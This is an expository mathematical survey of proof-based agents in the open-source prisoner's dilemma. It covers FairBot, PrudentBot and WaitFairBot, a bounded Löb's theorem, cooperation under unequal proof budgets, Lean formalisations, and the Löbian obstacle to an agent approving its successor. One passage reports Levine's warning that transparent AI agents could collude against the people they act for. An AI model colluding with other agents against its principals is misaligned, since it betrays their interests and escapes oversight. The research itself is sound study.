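Suppose one FairBot searches for proofs in a system T and the other in a system U. According to Barasz and colleagues, the two still cooperate if some system W meets three conditions: Löb's theorem holds for W, both T and U prove everything that W proves, and W can prove that they do. Write □ᵀφ for the statement that φ has a proof in T, and define □ᵁφ and □ᵂφ in the same way. Let A now be the statement that the T-FairBot cooperates with the U-FairBot, and B the statement that the U-FairBot cooperates with the T-FairBot.

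1. From the programs' code, W proves □ᵀB → A and □ᵁA → B.
2. W proves □ᵂ(A ∧ B) → (□ᵂA ∧ □ᵂB), as before.
3. Since W can prove that T and U contain it, W proves □ᵂB → □ᵀB and □ᵂA → □ᵁA. This step turns a proof in the shared system into one that each FairBot will accept.
4. Chaining these together, W proves □ᵂ(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. Löb's theorem, applied to W, shows that W proves A ∧ B.
6. T and U prove whatever W proves, so the T-FairBot finds a proof of B and the U-FairBot finds a proof of A. Both cooperate.

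The argument would fail at step 3 if we ran it in T alone, because a proof of A in T need not be a proof in U, and the U-FairBot acts only on proofs in U. T and U both prove every theorem of W, and the argument uses none of the axioms they add to W.

Those extra axioms can contradict each other. In Barasz and colleagues' example, one FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other searches in PA plus □⊥, the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Here W is PA, and both systems contain PA's proof that the FairBots cooperate.

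One of the players may have no axioms at all. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the move. The occasional unconditional cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. PA proves that if FairBot cooperates with this program, the program cooperates with FairBot. So a proof that the program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, both players again cooperate.

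### What a false axiom costs

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if its proof system is sound, because whatever the system proves about the opponent's move is then true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states a slightly weaker condition, that the system proves only true statements about what the programs involved do. PA plus □⊥ is consistent but fails even this condition.

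An opponent can exploit a FairBot that has the axiom that PA is inconsistent by searching PA for a contradiction and cooperating only if it finds one. No contradiction exists, so the opponent always defects. But PA proves that the opponent cooperates if PA is inconsistent, so the FairBot's extra axiom lets it prove in one step the false statement that the opponent cooperates. The FairBot therefore cooperates and receives 0, while the opponent receives 3. A FairBot that searches PA+1 defects against the same opponent and receives 1, because PA+1 is sound and cannot prove that the opponent cooperates.

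Opponents designed for other purposes can also exploit the false axiom. An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, so the axiom implies that any program cooperates if its only condition is that PA proves some particular statement. TrollBot, which Barasz and colleagues discuss, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, a program that always defects. The FairBot with the false axiom uses it to prove that TrollBot will cooperate, and so cooperates. But this FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PA doesn't prove that it cooperates there, and TrollBot defects. A plain PA FairBot, which can prove less, would have defected against TrollBot and avoided this loss.

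The danger comes only from opponents whose move depends on a search that never ends. If an opponent halts and defects, PA can prove that it defects by going through the computation step by step, and so can any system that contains PA, even one with false axioms. If that system is consistent, it can't also prove that the opponent cooperates. A FairBot that uses such a system therefore can't be exploited by an opponent that always halts, as long as the system is consistent.

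### PrudentBot and the need for a stronger check

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and scores 2, when defecting would have scored 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a real defect, because anything in nature that does not respond to predictions of a player's behaviour could count as a CooperateBot. For example, they say a person with a cold has no reason to infect friends to reward the virus for not mutating into something worse.

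Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy. It is unexploitable because PA is sound and PrudentBot never cooperates without a PA proof that the opponent cooperates.

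To cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a program has to consider how its opponent acts toward a third party such as DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program bases its move only on what is provable about the opponent's move against it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. This is because PA also proves that FairBot finds that proof and cooperates back. FairBot is then a provable cooperator, like CooperateBot, and the program has no other information to tell them apart.

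The DefectBot test needs PA+1 because it requires a proof that a search fails. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA already proves that DefectBot defects, so such a proof would make PA inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA+1 has as an axiom and PA can't prove. Oesterheld notes that if PA were inconsistent, every search would succeed, and all these programs would cooperate with everyone.

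If both of PrudentBot's checks used PA, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy, because both programs' defection against DefectBot depends on PA's consistency. Using PA+1 for both checks would not restore cooperation between copies, since each copy's defection against DefectBot would then depend on the consistency of PA+1. The DefectBot test therefore has to use a stronger system than the search for cooperation.

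PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate when PrudentBot uses PA+1 for its DefectBot test and PA for its other condition. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can confirm that this proof exists, so PA proves that FairBot passes the test. PrudentBot's remaining condition is the same as FairBot's, so Löb's theorem gives cooperation as it does for two FairBots. The same argument applies to two PrudentBots. Mennen (2017), in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, points out that FairBot and PrudentBot together form a strong Nash equilibrium, from which the players cannot profitably deviate even by acting jointly.

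Barasz and colleagues add that using a much higher PA+n for the DefectBot test gives PrudentBot more potential partners without making it less safe. For example, a FairBot that searches PA+1 defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't prove. The original PrudentBot, which tests with PA+1, therefore defects against this FairBot. The FairBot's system is sound, so it finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, and both get 1. If PrudentBot tests with PA+2, they cooperate and both get 2. In general, a PrudentBot that tests with PA+n cooperates with FairBots that search any level from PA to PA+(n−1). It remains unexploitable at every n because it still requires a PA proof that the opponent will cooperate.

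So a player can lose a partner by using stronger axioms, even true ones. But the original PrudentBot cooperates with the FairBot that searches PA plus the false axiom □⊥. By Gödel's second theorem, that system is consistent if PA is, and PA can prove this conditional. PA+1 can therefore prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, although it can't prove the same of the FairBot that searches PA+1. PrudentBot's test depends on whether PA+1 can prove the other player's system consistent, not on whether that system's axioms are true.

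*Yet more modal combat*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a program that uses a weak and a strong proof system without consulting a third party. It defects if the weak system proves that its opponent cooperates. Otherwise, it cooperates if the strong system proves this, and defects if neither does. With PA as the weak system and PA+1 as the strong one, the program exploits CooperateBot. It also cooperates with a copy of itself, because PA+1 can prove that the copy cooperates and PA can't. However, FairBot doesn't cooperate with it. FairBot would cooperate only if PA proved that the program cooperates with FairBot, and by the theorem of Barasz and colleagues, such a proof would force the program to cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

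### WaitFairBot

FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements are provable about how its opponent plays against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. Each modal agent checks provability in only finitely many levels of the tower PA+n, so it can miss cooperation that only a higher level can prove.

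WaitFairBot(K) is a family of programs that uses this limit. It cooperates if and only if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Since PA+K is in fact consistent, WaitFairBot(K) follows the same rule as a FairBot that searches PA+K. But a proof that it cooperates with anyone would also prove PA+K consistent, so no such proof exists in PA+K or any level below. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot(K) for large enough K. They only outline the proof, but a short version can be given by working through the tower level by level.

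For each level k, imagine that PA+k is inconsistent and that every system below it in the tower is consistent. At level 0, PA itself is inconsistent. These suppositions are all false, but PA cannot refute any of them. Under the supposition for level k, the following rules give the moves of modal agents:

- A search in PA succeeds if the statement holds at every level below k.
- A search in PA+n succeeds if the statement holds at every level from n to k−1. If there are no such levels, it succeeds automatically.

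As the level k increases, the moves eventually stop changing, and the final moves are the real ones because every PA+n is consistent. FairBot against DefectBot is the simplest case. FairBot cooperates at level 0, where every search succeeds, and defects from level 1 on because DefectBot defected at level 0. A statement is provable in PA+n if it holds at every level from n upwards, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects and PA does not, as we found before.

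WaitFairBot(K) defects against everyone at levels 0 to K, where PA+K is inconsistent. At each level k above K, it cooperates if its opponent cooperated at every level from K to k−1. Here is how it plays against a FairBot that searches PA+1, for K = 0 and K = 1, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

| Level | FairBot in PA+1 | WaitFairBot(0) | FairBot in PA+1 | WaitFairBot(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
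| 0 | C | D | C | D |
| 1 | C | C | C | D |
| 2 | C | C | D | C |
| 3 and above | C | C | D | D |

The FairBot ignores its opponent's move at level 0, since its search in PA+1 covers only levels from 1 up. WaitFairBot(0) cooperates by level 1, so both players cooperate from then on. WaitFairBot(1) still defects at level 1, so the FairBot defects at level 2 and every level after it. WaitFairBot(1) cooperates at level 2, but from level 3 on its search includes the FairBot's defection, so it defects too. Raising K from 0 to 1 therefore reduces each player's payoff from 2 to 1. More generally, a FairBot that searches PA+m cooperates with WaitFairBot(K) only if m is greater than K.

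The general proof uses the same idea. Take any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, let n be a level from which it always does so, and let K be at least n. The agent's move at level K depends only on what happens at lower levels, where WaitFairBot(K) plays like DefectBot, so the agent defects at level K. From level K+1 on, WaitFairBot(K) checks the agent's move at level K, so it also defects at those levels.

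Two copies of WaitFairBot(K) also defect against each other, because each is still defecting at level K. CooperateBot, however, reaches mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot, because it always cooperates without needing a proof about its opponent, and PA+K can prove that it cooperates.

WaitFairBot's stronger axioms alone don't explain the failure. A FairBot that searches PA cooperates with one that searches PA+K, however large K is, because both accept PA's proof that they cooperate. WaitFairBot(K) differs from the PA+K FairBot only in explicitly requiring PA+K to be consistent. This requirement is always met, but the weaker player can't prove that it is. So cooperation fails when the stronger player's cooperation depends on a fact that the weaker player can't prove.

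In an online discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, one reader objected that refusing to cooperate with opponents you can't predict amounts in practice to defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter. The reply was that it means defecting against anyone who won't let you find out how they will respond to you. A program can search very high levels and still act at once on any proof it finds at a low level, which lets weaker programs predict those moves. FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with such a program. Giving opaque opponents the benefit of the doubt would not solve the problem, because for any modal agent there is a WaitDefectBot that it can't distinguish from a WaitFairBot, and trusting both would reward programs for being opaque and then defecting.

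This reply seems right about the model, but it puts the burden on the stronger player. FairBot can win WaitFairBot's cooperation only by searching a higher level, and for any level it picks, there is some WaitFairBot that still won't cooperate with it.

### Machine-checked proofs and the model's assumptions

Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that computes the outcome between any two reasonably simple modal agents, and used it to check their results. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe ModalAgents, which A. M. Berns published in 2026. It formalises the theory of modal agents in the proof checker Lean and keeps the original assumption that proofs can be any length. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* instead formalises nine programs with limited proof search. Its system reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes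 between pairs of these programs without human help.

Informal arguments about these programs easily go wrong, so formal checking is useful. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell discussed a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects against every opponent once it can search long enough proofs. A proof that the program defects would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the "if" part would be false, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

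However, a machine-checked proof does not make the model more realistic. No one could run the original FairBot as a program, because its search may never end. Barasz and colleagues formally define their agents as formulas of arithmetic and rely on bounded versions of Löb's theorem to extend the results to real programs. They acknowledge that even these versions might need impractically long computations.

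The model also assumes that each player sees exactly the code that the other will run. If an opponent shows one program and runs another, FairBot may cooperate because of a sound proof about the wrong program. Barasz and colleagues call the reliable exchange of source code artificial and say their theorems do not show that rational agents will cooperate in practice. They think people's ability to read each other only very slightly resembles this exchange. Governments and companies may come closer, but Barasz and colleagues do not think the theorems apply straightforwardly to them either. Levine thinks AI agents could be far more transparent to each other than people are, and warns that they could then also collude against the people they act for.

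Duclaux and colleagues tested players with less information about their opponents. They used eight programs with limited but sufficiently large proof budgets, and gave each player only a probability distribution over which of the eight it faced. A program cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a high enough total probability. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed.

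When programs required a probability of 0.8 and the information concerned behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 gave mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which the more successful programs spread ended up cooperating. When programs required certainty, cooperation required full transparency. These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on the assumed answer to an unsolved problem about proof lengths, which affects two of the pairings. With the opposite answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

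## Theorems on proof-based players with different computing budgets

Two FairBots with limited proof budgets can cooperate even if one budget is much larger than the other, as long as both exceed a certain threshold. If the weaker program's budget is too small for the proof it needs, both programs defect, however much computing power the stronger one has.

DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot that searches only proofs of at most k symbols. Two copies of it cooperate once k is large enough. A bounded form of Löb's theorem supplies a proof that avoids the apparent regress, in which each copy needs a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, which would not fit in any budget. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and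 faculty what the two copies would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that both would defect.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Critch proved the bounded form of Löb's theorem in 2016. The journal version is Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". Suppose PA proves that, for every k above some number, p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols (□ₖp[k] → p[k]). Then PA proves p[k] for every k above some threshold k₂.

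DupocBot meets the assumption because, whenever a proof of at most k symbols shows that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy, the program finds that proof and cooperates.

The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem given earlier, but keeps track of lengths. It uses a second length j that is much smaller than k, for example j = (log₂ k)².

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a statement B[k] for which PA proves, for every k, that B[k] ↔ (□ⱼB[k] → p[k]).
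2. Suppose B[k] has a proof of at most j symbols. By checking that proof step by step, PA can also prove □ⱼB[k]. This second proof is longer than the first, but by a limited amount.
3. Together with step 1, the two proofs give a proof of p[k]. For large k, its length is still below k. So PA proves □ⱼB[k] → □ₖp[k].
4. The assumption □ₖp[k] → p[k] turns this into □ⱼB[k] → p[k], which is equivalent to B[k]. So PA has a single proof that B[k] holds for all large k.
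5. Writing a particular k into that proof adds only a multiple of log k symbols. For large k, the result has fewer than j symbols, so □ⱼB[k] is true, and PA can prove this too. By step 4, PA proves p[k].

The length j must therefore eventually exceed every multiple of log k, so that step 5 has room to write down k, and stay far enough below k that the longer proof in step 3 still fits.

The theorem also holds if the assumption concerns proofs of at most f(k) symbols, as long as f(k) leaves room for such a j. Critch and colleagues assume that checking a proof lengthens it by at most a constant factor, in which case f(k) only has to exceed every multiple of log k eventually. (Their printed definition asks for just one positive multiple, which is too weak. If the multiple is small enough, no proof within the limit can even contain the number k, so a false p[k] would meet the assumption trivially.)

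Pavel Pudlák had already studied proofs of bounded length. Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* explains that his results did not quite apply, because the programs in question often refer to the lengths of proofs about themselves. Most of Critch's work went into solving this problem.

CupodBot(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", follows the reverse rule and defects only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. For large k, two copies defect against each other, as in the unlimited case.

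Löb's theorem also applies to programs that require only a high probability of cooperation. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. With large budgets, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 90 per cent if q is 0.95.

### Cooperation between unequal budgets

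Suppose one program has budget m and the other has budget n. Critch proved that there is a threshold such that the programs cooperate whenever m and n both exceed it, however much m and n differ. The theorem covers programs of different designs, provided each is fair, which roughly means that it always cooperates with an opponent whose cooperation is easy to verify.

For this result, Critch lets a program with budget m search proofs of up to m + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of its opponent's code and G(ℓ) grows faster than any multiple of ℓ, as ℓ² does.

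Suppose there were no allowance, and a DupocBot with a budget of 10,000 symbols met one whose budget was a number with 20,000 digits. The sentence "my opponent cooperates with me" has to include the opponent's code, which contains that number, so the weaker program could not write the sentence down, let alone prove it. No physical computer has a budget that large, but an opponent whose code was a million symbols long for some other reason would cause the same problem.

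To see where the allowance enters the proof, let p[k] be the statement that the two programs cooperate for all m and n greater than k. Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Writing the actual budgets into this proof adds a multiple of log m + log n symbols. The program with budget m has at least m/2 symbols to spare, which is enough for the log m part. But if n is enormous, log n may be larger than m. The allowance covers the log n part because the opponent's code contains n, so the code is at least about log n symbols long. So for large k, both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate, which makes p[k] true. The bounded form of Löb's theorem then shows that PA proves p[k] once k is large enough.

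### When only one budget is too small

The theorem does not determine the outcome below the threshold, but soundness still restricts it. Each DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other does, and a sound proof system cannot prove something false, so two DupocBots must either both cooperate or both defect.

Suppose one of the two programs has too small a budget to find any proof that its opponent cooperates. It defects, so "the weaker program cooperates" is false and has no proof of any length. The stronger program's search therefore fails too, and it also defects. Each gets 1 instead of 2. The stronger program may be able to work out exactly why the weaker one's search fails, but this does not help it.

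Sometimes the weaker program is limited by running time rather than proof length. Searching all strings in alphabetical order takes exponential time, but Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A strong player could therefore help a weak one by supplying the proof, as long as the weak player's program checks it first and the proof fits within its budget.

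Whether a small budget hurts or helps a player depends on what its program does when a proof search fails. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CupodBot(10) plays DefectBot. No proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 symbols, so CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. With a budget of a billion symbols, it finds a proof, defects and gets 1. A small budget helps DupocBot(10) against CooperateBot. It fails to prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so it defects and gets 3, whereas a DupocBot with a large budget finds the proof, cooperates and gets 2.

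### Stevens's objection

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) objected that Critch's threshold might not be an ordinary number. PA has nonstandard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). A program that reasons in PA cannot rule these models out. Stevens argued that if the threshold were one of the extra numbers, the theorem would still hold, but every real budget would be below it. Two real FairBots might then never find the proof they need.

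The objection fails because the threshold is chosen outside PA. By the theorem, there is an ordinary number k₂ such that PA proves p[k] for all k greater than k₂. That proof is a finite string with k₂ written in it. Since PA is sound, what it proves about ordinary numbers is true, and a FairBot searches ordinary finite strings regardless of what other models its axioms have. Critch and colleagues restate a special case of the 2019 theorem with k₂ explicitly a natural number, although they do not mention Stevens. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version in Lean whose threshold is also an ordinary number.

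Stevens's worry would be reasonable for an unsound system. For example, PA plus the false axiom □⊥ proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, but no ordinary number does.

An ordinary threshold may still be too large for any real computer. Duclaux and colleagues show that their thresholds exist without computing them. They prove that checking a proof in their system lengthens it at most polynomially, with degree 16, rather than assuming the stronger bound of a constant factor. With j = (log₂ k)², the expanded proof in the argument above could then have around (log₂ k)³² symbols. Ignoring constants, this stays below k only once k exceeds 2^256, or about 10^77. A better choice of j would lower this threshold, and the shortest proofs may be far shorter than the argument guarantees. Critch and colleagues conjecture that with a cleverer search, two DupocBots could reach cooperation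 on an ordinary retail computer.

### Certifying that a search failed

Some programs cooperate only because their search for a proof fails. To cooperate with them, DupocBot has to prove that the search fails, which is harder than proving that a search succeeds. A search's success can be proved by checking the proof it found, which takes a number of symbols polynomial in that proof's length. A failed search produces no proof to check. Its failure could be shown by going through every string up to the length limit, but with 50 symbols and a limit of only 100, there are nearly 10^170 strings.

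Duclaux and colleagues use a self-contradicting program, AntiBot, to show that no general shortcut fits within the search's own budget. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and make the proved statement false, which is impossible in a sound system. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, which means that the statement "AntiBot defects against its copy" is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

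This difficulty determines how DupocBot plays against a program called CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot(k)'s. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot(k), the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, also within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If it can, both get 2. Otherwise, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

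Nobody knows which of these happens for large k. A system that proves a contradiction proves every statement, including that DupocBot's code is CupodBot's. So a proof that the search fails also shows that the system has no proof of a contradiction shorter than about k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use the name "bounded consistency problem" for the question of whether a system can prove, in about n symbols, that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Their system can prove that statement for each n, but the proof may need far more than n symbols.

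The lower bound of Harvey Friedman and Pudlák mentioned earlier, a fixed power of n, doesn't settle the question, and neither does Pudlák's stronger bound of n divided by the square of its logarithm. When n is a million, the stronger bound is about 2,500 symbols, up to a constant factor, so it doesn't rule out a proof of a million symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues give both programs the same budget. A sufficiently unequal pair of budgets would settle the outcome, in a direction that depends on which program is stronger:

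- If DupocBot's budget is much larger, it finds the proof and both cooperate. Checking every string is always enough, and Pudlák showed that systems like PA have much shorter proofs of their consistency up to n symbols, with a length polynomial in n. DupocBot's budget therefore only needs to be some fixed power of CupodTrollBot's.
- If CupodTrollBot's budget n is much larger, the Friedman–Pudlák bound applies. The proof that DupocBot needs grows at least as fast as a fixed power of n, so for large enough n it no longer fits. DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

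In the second case, extra computing power lowers CupodTrollBot's payoff by 2. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot at every budget, but when its budget is large, its cooperation is too hard for DupocBot to verify, so DupocBot defects.

### PrudentBot with a budget

In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded analogues of its results had not yet been proved. Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but exploits CooperateBot, has a bounded version. Duclaux and colleagues built one that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, using at most k symbols for each proof.

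The bounded PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot as intended, but its moves against DupocBot and a copy of itself depend on the bounded consistency problem. Both of these opponents defect against DefectBot only because a proof search fails. If a proof of that failure fits within k symbols, the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with both for large k. Otherwise, all of them defect.

The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1, a stronger system, for the DefectBot test. A bounded program can instead use a larger budget for that test than for its search for a proof of cooperation. This should restore cooperation with DupocBot if the proof system can also prove, within the smaller budget, that the longer search succeeds.

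Several other outcomes are open for the same reason. They include DupocBot's games against DBot and EBot, whose outcomes had to be assumed in the transparency experiments described earlier. Another is CupodBot's game against a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". That game has three possible outcomes, depending on whether two such proofs fit within the budget.

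### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that for large k, DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k) while CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, with cooperation and defection exchanged, which suggests that they make opposite moves. DupocBot would then have to be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. But Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument, because exchanging the moves in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If the checker represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a statement and its mirror image might have shortest proofs of different lengths.

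Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a symmetric proof system. They add two symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof then gives an equally long proof of the mirror-image statement. The two searches therefore both succeed or both fail, and the programs make opposite moves. So DupocBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates at every budget k.

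This theorem applies to equal budgets, and the outcome changes if DupocBot's budget is much larger. Suppose CupodBot has budget k and DupocBot has a budget above 2^k, and neither budget increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any sentence about DupocBot's move must include DupocBot's budget, which takes more than k symbols to write in binary. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so CupodBot cannot prove anything about DupocBot's move, and it cooperates. For large k, DupocBot can easily use this argument to prove that CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot therefore cooperates too, and gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have got with a budget of k.

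Exchanging the two moves gives the opposite case, in which CupodBot has the larger budget. DupocBot can't prove anything about CupodBot's move and defects, and CupodBot proves this and also defects. The table shows the payoffs for large k, with DupocBot's first:

| Budgets | DupocBot against CupodBot | DupocBot against CupodTrollBot |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3, 0 | 3, 0 or 2, 2 (open) |
| DupocBot's exponentially larger | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
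| Opponent's exponentially larger | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

When these two programs start with equal budgets, giving one of them an exponentially larger budget therefore raises its payoff by 1 if it is CupodBot and lowers it by 1 if it is DupocBot. DupocBot does worse because the larger budget lets it find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and its rule then requires it to cooperate too. Catching up with a much stronger opponent has the reverse effect, raising DupocBot's payoff from 1 to 3 and lowering CupodBot's from 2 to 0.

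Duclaux and colleagues checked their equal-budget results in Lean, in what they believe is the first formalization of this theory with limited budgets. The formalization has about 159,000 lines, including about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every proof, so instead of trusting the agents, readers have to trust Lean, the logic library that the work builds on, and ten definitions of the programs and the proof system. Where an outcome is still open, the formalization proves how that outcome depends on whether the required proof fits within the budget.

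## Theorems on trusting a reasoner as strong as oneself or stronger

A consistent system such as PA cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it proved □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ") for every sentence φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Researchers who study self-improving AI call this limit the Löbian obstacle. *Vingean Reflection* (2015) explains that the obstacle seems to prevent an agent from trusting its future self to prove actions safe, unless the agent can predict which actions those will be.

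A reasoner that accepts PA and reads a PA proof of φ accepts φ, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. Difficulties arise with proofs the reasoner hasn't seen yet, and with proofs from axioms it doesn't accept.

### A PA supervisor who reads a ZFC proof

Suppose a supervisor accepts only PA and receives a ZFC proof of a statement φ about numbers. The supervisor can check each step mechanically, so PA is enough to establish that ZFC proves φ. But this doesn't establish φ, because ZFC's axioms go beyond PA's and the supervisor has no proof that they are reliable.

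How much more the supervisor must assume depends on the form of φ. Many statements say that no number has a certain property, where a computer can check whether any given number has it. Fermat's Last Theorem is an example, since a computer can test any proposed solution to Fermat's equation. For a statement of this form, the supervisor only has to assume that ZFC is consistent:

1. Suppose φ is false. Then some number n has the property.
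2. A finite calculation shows that n has it, and PA can write out that calculation as a proof. So can ZFC, which proves everything that PA proves about numbers.
3. ZFC also proves φ, which implies that n does not have the property. So ZFC proves a contradiction.
4. If ZFC is consistent, φ is therefore true.

The whole argument works in PA, so the supervisor can accept φ without believing in infinite sets. In the 1920s, David Hilbert hoped to justify the mathematics of the infinite in this way, by proving its consistency with elementary methods. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, because ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Moving up the tower PA+n doesn't help, because ZFC proves every theorem of every level. The supervisor has to add the consistency of ZFC as a new axiom or do without the result.

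No assumption weaker than consistency covers all statements of this form. For example, "No number equals itself" is false, so trusting ZFC about it means assuming that ZFC doesn't prove it, which is the same as assuming that ZFC is consistent. The supervisor can assume less if the conclusion only has to cover a finite range of numbers. To conclude that no number below 10^100 has the property, the supervisor only needs to assume that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction up to roughly the length of the given proof plus the longest calculation for a single number.

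Consistency isn't enough to justify trusting a proof that a number with a given property exists, since PA plus the axiom □⊥ is consistent but proves a false statement of this kind. Goodstein's theorem is in effect the claim that certain computations always stop. To accept the theorem because ZFC proves it, the supervisor can assume that whenever ZFC proves that a computation stops, the computation does stop. Statements that alternate more often between "every" and "some" require stronger assumptions. To accept whatever ZFC proves about numbers, the supervisor has to assume "if ZFC proves φ, then φ" for every φ in the language of arithmetic, and no single sentence of that language can express this.

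All these assumptions concern the axioms, so the supervisor can rely on a valid proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

### Approving a successor

An agent that builds another agent usually has to approve the new agent before that agent has produced any proofs to read. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

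In a simple version, an agent takes an action only if a system T proves that the action is safe. The agent must decide whether to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in T that every action the successor takes will be safe. T proves from the successor's code that the successor takes only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that these actions are safe, the agent also needs T to prove that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

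Suppose T proves that detonating a bomb is unsafe, and the successor would detonate it if it found a proof in T that doing so is safe. If T is consistent, no such proof exists. But if T were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that detonating the bomb is safe. So T can prove that the successor never detonates the bomb only if T can prove its own consistency, which a consistent T can't do. The agent therefore refuses to hand over to a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if T is sound and the handover would be safe.

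Whether an agent can trust its successor can depend on the order in which the successor considers its options. In the post *a simple model of the loebstacle*, each agent in a chain can quit, continue the chain or explode. Trust is possible if each agent considers quitting first and continuing second, because an inconsistent system would then only make the successor quit. Trust fails if the agents have to consider exploding before they can evaluate continuing correctly. The post concludes that this is not a robust foundation for trusting successors.

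An agent with stronger axioms can approve a weaker successor. If "safe" means that nothing bad ever happens, a claim of safety is a claim that no moment has a certain property, and the supervisor's argument above applies. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that whatever PA proves safe is safe. An agent that uses PA+1 can therefore approve a successor that uses PA, one that uses PA+2 can approve a successor that uses PA+1, and so on.

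But each successor then proves fewer theorems than the agent that built it, and may need much longer proofs for the theorems it can still prove. If the first agent uses PA+100, the agent after 100 handovers uses PA and can't approve a successor that also uses PA. Starting with a number higher than 100 only postpones the point where this happens. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that there is no computable infinite list of consistent systems containing PA in which each system proves the next one consistent.

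Approving a stronger successor is harder still. An agent that uses PA can't approve a successor that uses PA+1 in this way, because it would have to prove PA+1 consistent, which would also prove PA consistent.

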